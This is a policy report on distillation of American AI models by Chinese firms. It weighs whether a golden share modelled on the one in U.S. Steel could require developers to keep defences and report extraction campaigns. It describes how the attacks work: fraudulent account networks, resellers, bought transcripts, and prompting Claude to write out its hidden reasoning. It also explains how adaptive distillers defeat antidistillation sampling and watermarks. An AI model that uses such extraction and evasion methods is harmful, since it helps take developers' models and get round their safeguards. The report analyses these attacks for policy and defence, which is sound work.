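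Libon and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the original models and data. When they let the distiller do some ordinary processing of the collected text before training, the student's accuracy rose significantly above the published result. The processing needed no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, and it happens on the distiller's own computers, where the developer can't prevent it. They found that small changes in the assumptions could reverse the conclusion about whether the defence worked. They also cite similar work by Allouah and colleagues, who found such defences much less effective against a student that adapts to them.

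Defences against jailbreaks have also looked strong until someone tested them with an attacker who adapted. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic had internal and external teams try to get past its distillation classifiers, then fixed the weaknesses they found. That is a better test than a fixed set of prompts, but outsiders can't judge it without the results. Libon and colleagues worry that regulators will treat a defence as reliable because it passed a weak test, and a government shareholder could make the same mistake.

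### Watermarks that a student may inherit

A watermark could provide evidence of distillation, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

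A student model trained on enough watermarked answers can pick up the same preference, so the developer could look for it in the student's output. Finding it could provide evidence of training, which the accusations against Chinese companies mostly lack, but none of Anthropic's published attributions cites a watermark.

A watermark that only slightly favours certain words does little harm to the writing, but strengthening that preference makes the watermark easier to detect and the writing worse. Watermarking also requires a choice of words, which the correct answer to a sum usually doesn't allow. Even a clear match wouldn't show how DeepSeek got the text, since V3-Base could have picked up a watermark from OpenAI answers in the web pages it was trained on.

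### Sharing signals between companies

A developer sees only its own traffic, but distillers often use several developers' models and share resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one network can expose several campaigns. In Z.AI's cybersecurity campaign, another American developer's model solved the problems and Claude mainly graded its answers, so neither developer could have seen the whole process from its own records.

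Anthropic already exchanges such signals with other companies, but nobody has published how many accounts this has exposed or how much extraction it has prevented. Sharing could also spread mistakes. If several providers acted on the same false match, a legitimate customer could lose access to all of them, so the providers would need a shared way to correct errors as well as report suspects.

### Answers that developers can't recall

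Some distillers don't need an account with the developer. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, apparently to collect exchanges from the reseller's customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes purchased conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. Encryption and summaries reduce what such transcripts contain, but the visible answers remain. Reducing this trade would probably require legal penalties for resellers as well as technical defences.

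A developer also cannot retrieve answers that people have posted online or that a distiller has saved. The new restrictions on Claude's reasoning came after Anthropic had counted more than 200 million exchanges, including those it reported in February. A company that kept the useful exchanges can train each new student model on them, although they will become less valuable as better models appear.

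Developers also can't make an answer useless for training while keeping it fully useful to the customer. A worked solution that helps a programmer fix a bug contains information a student model can learn from. Removing the explanation makes the solution less useful for training, but also less helpful to a programmer who wants to understand the fix. Developers have even less room to compromise when a distiller uses the teacher model to grade its student's proofs, because the distiller needs only a reliable "yes" or "no", which contains no reasoning to hide.

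## Whether a special share can be written to cover it

Developers choose their own defences against distillation and can weaken them at any time. A government could have a say in those choices through a special share if its consent rights covered how the company runs its service as well as who owns it. The US government already holds consent rights over operations at U.S. Steel, where they protect steelworks and wages.

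### What the U.S. Steel share covers

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, completed its purchase of U.S. Steel in June 2025 after agreeing to give the US government a golden share. The government can't transfer the share and receives no dividends from it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). But the government can appoint one director, and U.S. Steel needs the government's written consent for the decisions listed in Article VI of its charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list as it stood in June 2025.

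| Subject | What U.S. Steel may not do without consent |
|---|---|
| Plants | Close, idle or sell Granite City Works before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035 |
| Investment | Reduce, waive or delay the capital spending it has promised |
| Prices | Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index |
| Pay | Reduce employees' base salaries before June 2030 |
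| Supplies | Make material changes to its sources of steel and raw materials in the US, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers |
| Trade cases | Fail to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions |
| Acquisitions | Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers |
| Foreign aid | Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions |
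| Identity | Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad |
| Charter | Change the charter, with one exception |

Only the entry on plants covers a sale, and most of the others apply even when there is no deal. A special share can therefore control how a company operates.

The government used this power within about three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, in Illinois. The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics. The company kept the plant open, although it might have argued that it didn't need consent, because the charter exempts temporary idling.

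Under the June 2025 charter, consent comes from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the power belongs to "whoever the president is", which contradicts the charter. In his November *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, Trump (2025) chose an under secretary of commerce as his designee and a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director. The letter cites a newer version of the charter, so some of the June wording may have changed.

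### Why a veto needs a decision to refuse

At Granite City, the government learned of U.S. Steel's plan while the company could still drop it. The government has no such opportunity with a distillation campaign, because the distiller works for another company and acts without telling the developer. The developer has made no proposal that the government could refuse.

A veto can cover the developer's own decisions that affect distillation, such as when to release a model, how much of its reasoning to show and which cloud companies may resell it. But it can't cover what a distiller does afterwards with an ordinary-looking account.

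A continuing duty requires the company to keep doing something whether or not it proposes a change. U.S. Steel's clause on trade cases comes close. The company needs consent to "fail to follow" a recommendation, so it must either follow it or ask permission not to. An AI developer's charter could use the same wording to require consent for any failure to maintain its defences.

The difficulty is finding a remedy for a breach. Under U.S. Steel's charter, an act that lacks the required consent is "null and void", so a court can treat the unapproved sale of a plant as if it had never happened. But if a developer neglects its defences for six months, there is no transaction to cancel. The government would need a court order making the company restore the defences, or a financial penalty for the time they were down.

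### Five clauses and a test campaign

The five clauses below are illustrations written for this report and don't come from any government or company. A "covered model" is one that the government and the developer have agreed to list.

| Subject | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Access | The company shall not transfer a covered model without consent. "Transfer" includes giving any person access to the model's answers. |
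| Release | The company shall not, without consent, release a covered model or show customers its reasoning traces. |
| Defences | The company shall maintain the defences listed in a confidential schedule, and shall not weaken them without consent. |
| Reporting | The company shall report any suspected distillation campaign of more than 100,000 exchanges within 72 hours, preserve the records and let the government's auditor inspect them. |
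| Customers | The company shall not, without consent, supply any foreign customer, or supply any customer with more than 100,000 exchanges a month. |

The test is a campaign of 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. These are the combined totals that Anthropic gave in February 2026 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, treated here as a single campaign. The average account sent

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

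Accounts varied widely around this average. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, sent through only "hundreds" of accounts. If there were 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, while the other 23,500 accounts averaged about 560.

### Counting access as a transfer

The access clause would fill the most obvious gap in an ordinary transfer clause, which covers the model's weights but not its answers. Opening each of the 24,000 accounts would trigger the access clause. The developer would be in breach every time, even though it was the distillers who lied, because a company's charter binds the company and not its customers.

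Taken literally, the clause would also require consent for every honest user. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At ten minutes per user, reviewing 100 million users would take about 8,300 officials a year. The government would therefore have to give blanket consent for ordinary customers, and the 24,000 accounts would have looked like ordinary customers when they were opened.

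The drafter could exclude distillers from the blanket consent. The developer would then breach the clause whenever it unknowingly served a distiller, and could avoid that risk only by checking every customer or serving far fewer people. The June 2026 shutdown, when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide because it couldn't exclude foreigners quickly, shows how disruptive that could be. If the clause applied only when the developer knew a customer was a distiller, it would add little, since developers already ban distillers they identify.

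U.S. Steel's remedy could even help the distiller, because if the contract behind a fraudulent account were void from the start, the developer might lose its claim for breach. The charter would need to end the customer's access while keeping the customer's promises enforceable.

### Consent to a release

The release clause suits a veto because the developer chooses a date, asks for consent and waits for an answer. If the government refused, it would keep the new model from the test campaign, but also from every paying customer. If it consented, the campaign could go ahead without anyone breaching the clause.

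The government could instead consent in stages, first to a release for a few hundred known organisations and later to a public one. Distillers would have to get into a small group whose members the developer had checked, which is much harder than opening accounts with false names. This could seriously delay a distiller such as MiniMax, which moved much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. But the delay would last only until the public release, and honest customers outside the group would have to wait just as long.

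Requiring the special shareholder's consent to reveal reasoning traces would mostly preserve current practice, because the leading developers already hide them. It would stop a developer from showing full traces again to please its customers, but it would not have stopped DeepSeek from asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, because Anthropic never decided to reveal that text.

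If a developer released a model without consent, a court could order it to withdraw the model but couldn't recover the answers that distillers had already saved. The main drawback of a release clause is delay, though developers have already faced such delays without any government shareholding. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (2026), OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model without prior approval. A release clause would give the government a legal right to require that approval.

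### A duty to maintain defences

The schedule attached to the defences clause might list identity checks, searches for linked accounts, classifiers and hidden reasoning. It would need to be confidential because a published list would help distillers. The national security agreement behind the U.S. Steel share, which isn't public, is a precedent.

Under the clause, the developer would need consent to weaken a listed defence, which is a veto over a decision. It would also have a continuing duty to keep each defence working, which it would breach by letting a classifier go out of date or leaving the team that runs it without staff.

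Whether the test campaign puts the developer in breach depends on what the developer promised. If it promised only to run the listed defences, and was running them, it would not be in breach even though 16 million exchanges got through. The government would have a record of the developer's efforts, but those efforts would not have kept the answers from the distillers. Without independent measurements, the government also couldn't easily tell whether the schedule was strict enough.

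A promise about results gives the developer a reason not to look for extraction, even though it seems tougher. If the penalty were $1 for each exchange that distillers extracted, a developer that found all 16 million would owe $16 million, while one with poor detection that found only 2 million would owe $2 million. To avoid this, the penalty would have to depend on an outside estimate of the extraction, or on whether the developer had neglected its work.

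A fixed schedule also becomes outdated as distillers change their methods. If the developer needed consent for every change, it might have to keep a weak classifier running while officials considered a better one. The clause could let the developer strengthen a defence and tell the government afterwards, and require consent only for changes that reduce protection. The two sides would sometimes disagree about whether a change reduces protection.

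### A duty to report and an auditor to check

The reporting clause suits the test campaign best, and it doesn't require the government to stop anything. Its threshold applies to a whole campaign, so splitting the traffic among 24,000 accounts doesn't avoid it. Even DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges would have met the threshold. The party in breach would be a developer that suspected a campaign and didn't report it, not the distillers.

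Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign early, so a report within 72 hours would have let the government warn other developers, or consider sanctions and chip controls, while MiniMax was still turning the data into a product. Those powers come from other laws, so the report would be useful only if officials were ready to use them. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with the authorities, but it decides what to share and when.

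A developer that didn't look for distillers would have nothing to report, so the clause includes an auditor. The auditor could test samples of traffic, check how the developer counts exchanges and examine figures such as Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% reduction. If the developer refused, a court could order it to open its records. Under U.S. Steel's special share, the government can instead appoint a director, which is a weaker check because the director would see board papers but probably not account logs.

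Audits require the developer to keep records that customers may want it to delete. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". An auditor who arrived more than 30 days after the copying might find little, so the developer would have to keep suspicious traffic for longer. Some of that traffic would come from innocent people, especially where a proxy service had mixed their requests with a distiller's. The auditor's powers to read prompts and pass names to other agencies would need limits.

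### Consent for large or foreign customers

The customer clause would miss almost the whole test campaign. The average account sent 670 exchanges in total, far below the threshold of 100,000 a month. Lowering the threshold to 500 would catch many of the accounts, but also many ordinary customers. A programmer who sends 30 requests each working day passes 670 in about five weeks.

The rule on foreign customers fails for another reason, which is that the government would never be asked about foreign customers who hide who they are. Anthropic already refused to serve companies in China, which is stricter than requiring consent, and the distillers got in this way.

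Rolls-Royce's special share adds connected disposals together, and a developer could likewise treat accounts under common control as one customer. The test campaign would then easily exceed the threshold. But the developer must first discover that the accounts are connected, and by then it would want to close them instead of asking for consent to keep serving them.

The clause is more useful against open deals. If a foreign AI company tried to buy ten million exchanges in its own name, the developer would know the buyer and the size of the contract, and the government could refuse consent before the sale. The clause would also cover a contract that let the buyer distil the model, which neither of the two bills in Congress would treat as an attack. If the developer went ahead without consent, a court could cancel the rest of the contract.

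The approval requirement would burden normal business. A foreign bank that needed a million exchanges a month would have to wait for an American official to approve it, and might choose a supplier that could start at once. The government would also learn who the developer's largest customers were, which some of those customers might dislike.

### Conditions attached to an investment approval

The U.S. Steel share was one part of a wider agreement. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel Corporation* (2025) prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". According to S&P Global, the terms the companies disclosed include $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a duty to maintain production capacity. So a government can attach continuing duties as well as vetoes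 to its approval of a purchase.

A Harvard Law Review comment, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, explains that CFIUS agreements normally set fixed rules, such as which posts must go to US citizens, while a golden share lets the government decide case by case and gives the company a chance to argue for a particular decision. The comment describes this flexibility as an advantage. For distillation, though, fixed rules would be better for defences and reporting, because both have to operate every day. Case-by-case consent would suit a model release or a large foreign contract.

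Breaking investment conditions can also carry a heavier penalty, because the company may lose permission for the deal itself. But a government would hesitate to force the sale of a company over a late report. The Harvard Law Review comment describes the golden share rights as enforceable, but cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman's view, written for the Atlantic Council, that the government's enforcement options are relatively weak. Both investment conditions and a special share would need smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

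The larger obstacle is that CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investment to review. If a foreign fund wanted 10% of an American developer and a seat on its board, CFIUS could ask for better defences and prompt reporting as conditions of approval.

Even if there is an investor to review, the conditions must address the security risk that the investment creates. Chinese companies distilled American models before any such fund appeared, so the link between the investment and distillation would be weak. Challenging the conditions in court would still be difficult, because the law bars courts from reviewing the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. The investor and the developer could avoid the conditions by abandoning the deal.

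Government policy is another reason to expect few of these arrangements. Holland & Knight notes that the U.S. Steel share conflicts with Trump's own investment policy, which tells CFIUS to stop using overly complex and open-ended agreements.

### The government as gatekeeper

R Street objects that a government with a golden share in an AI company could influence what the public reads and believes. It asks whether model outputs, content policies and release decisions would follow the executive branch's wishes, and warns that the usual checks fail when one body is both regulator and shareholder. The danger is greatest under the release clause, because an official who disliked a model's political answers could hold it back and cite security as the reason.

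U.S. Steel's consent clause offers little protection against that. It doesn't require the government to base a refusal on any particular grounds, and during Trump's presidency it leaves the decision to him or his designee. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Mrvan, members of Congress wrote that it was unclear how the government would make its decisions or whom it would consult.

A better clause could limit refusals to stated security risks, require written reasons and treat silence after ten days as consent. It could also exclude releases altogether. The defences and reporting clauses give officials no say over a model's opinions, although an auditor could still misuse what customers had written. The courts would have to enforce these limits, and they usually give the executive branch wide latitude on national security.

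Axios points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to restrict a model, because it could gain or lose from the decision. Tom's Hardware values a 5% stake at roughly $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its March 2026 funding round. If refusing a release cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth, the government's stake would lose about $4.3 billion in value. A special share without dividends, like the one in U.S. Steel, avoids this problem as long as the government doesn't also hold ordinary shares.

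### One developer or all of them

A clause in one company's charter doesn't bind its competitors. If OpenAI alone had to maintain strict defences, distillers could switch to Claude or Gemini, as Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta after losing access elsewhere. OpenAI would bear the cost of the checks, and much of their benefit would be lost.

The government could try to get the same share in every leading developer. Altman has proposed that each contribute 5% of its equity, but Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have given no sign that they would take part. His proposal also concerns a share of the profits, and developers would probably be less willing to accept a duty to admit auditors. American Action Forum also sees a risk to competition, because government representatives on several rival boards would all answer to the same shareholder and might steer the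 whole industry. Shares that carried reporting duties but no right to appoint directors would reduce that risk.

A statute could impose the same duties on every developer. It could also punish distillers and resellers, which no company charter can do. In writing it, Congress could decide openly how much power officials should have. Both companies at the centre of the stake discussions have asked for legislation on AI safety, though not specifically on distillation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. After the June shutdown order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

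Congress hasn't passed either of its two distillation bills, and supporters of a special share could argue that legislation is slow, while a negotiated agreement can be updated as distillers change their methods. But American Action Forum expects that even OpenAI's own proposal would need Congress to create a fund and choose an agency to hold the shares. If legislators have to act anyway, they could write the defences and reporting duties into law and let an agency update the details. A special share with no economic value might not need the same legislation, but the government would still have to persuade the developer to issue it. It could refuse to approve the purchase of U.S. Steel, but it has no equivalent power over an American developer that isn't seeking a foreign buyer.

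A special share makes more sense for rare decisions by a single company, such as selling a copy of its weights or licensing a foreign competitor to distil its model. In those cases the company knows what it is about to do, and the holder of the special share can stop it by refusing consent. Requirements for defences and reporting protect much less if they apply to only one developer, so they belong in a statute.
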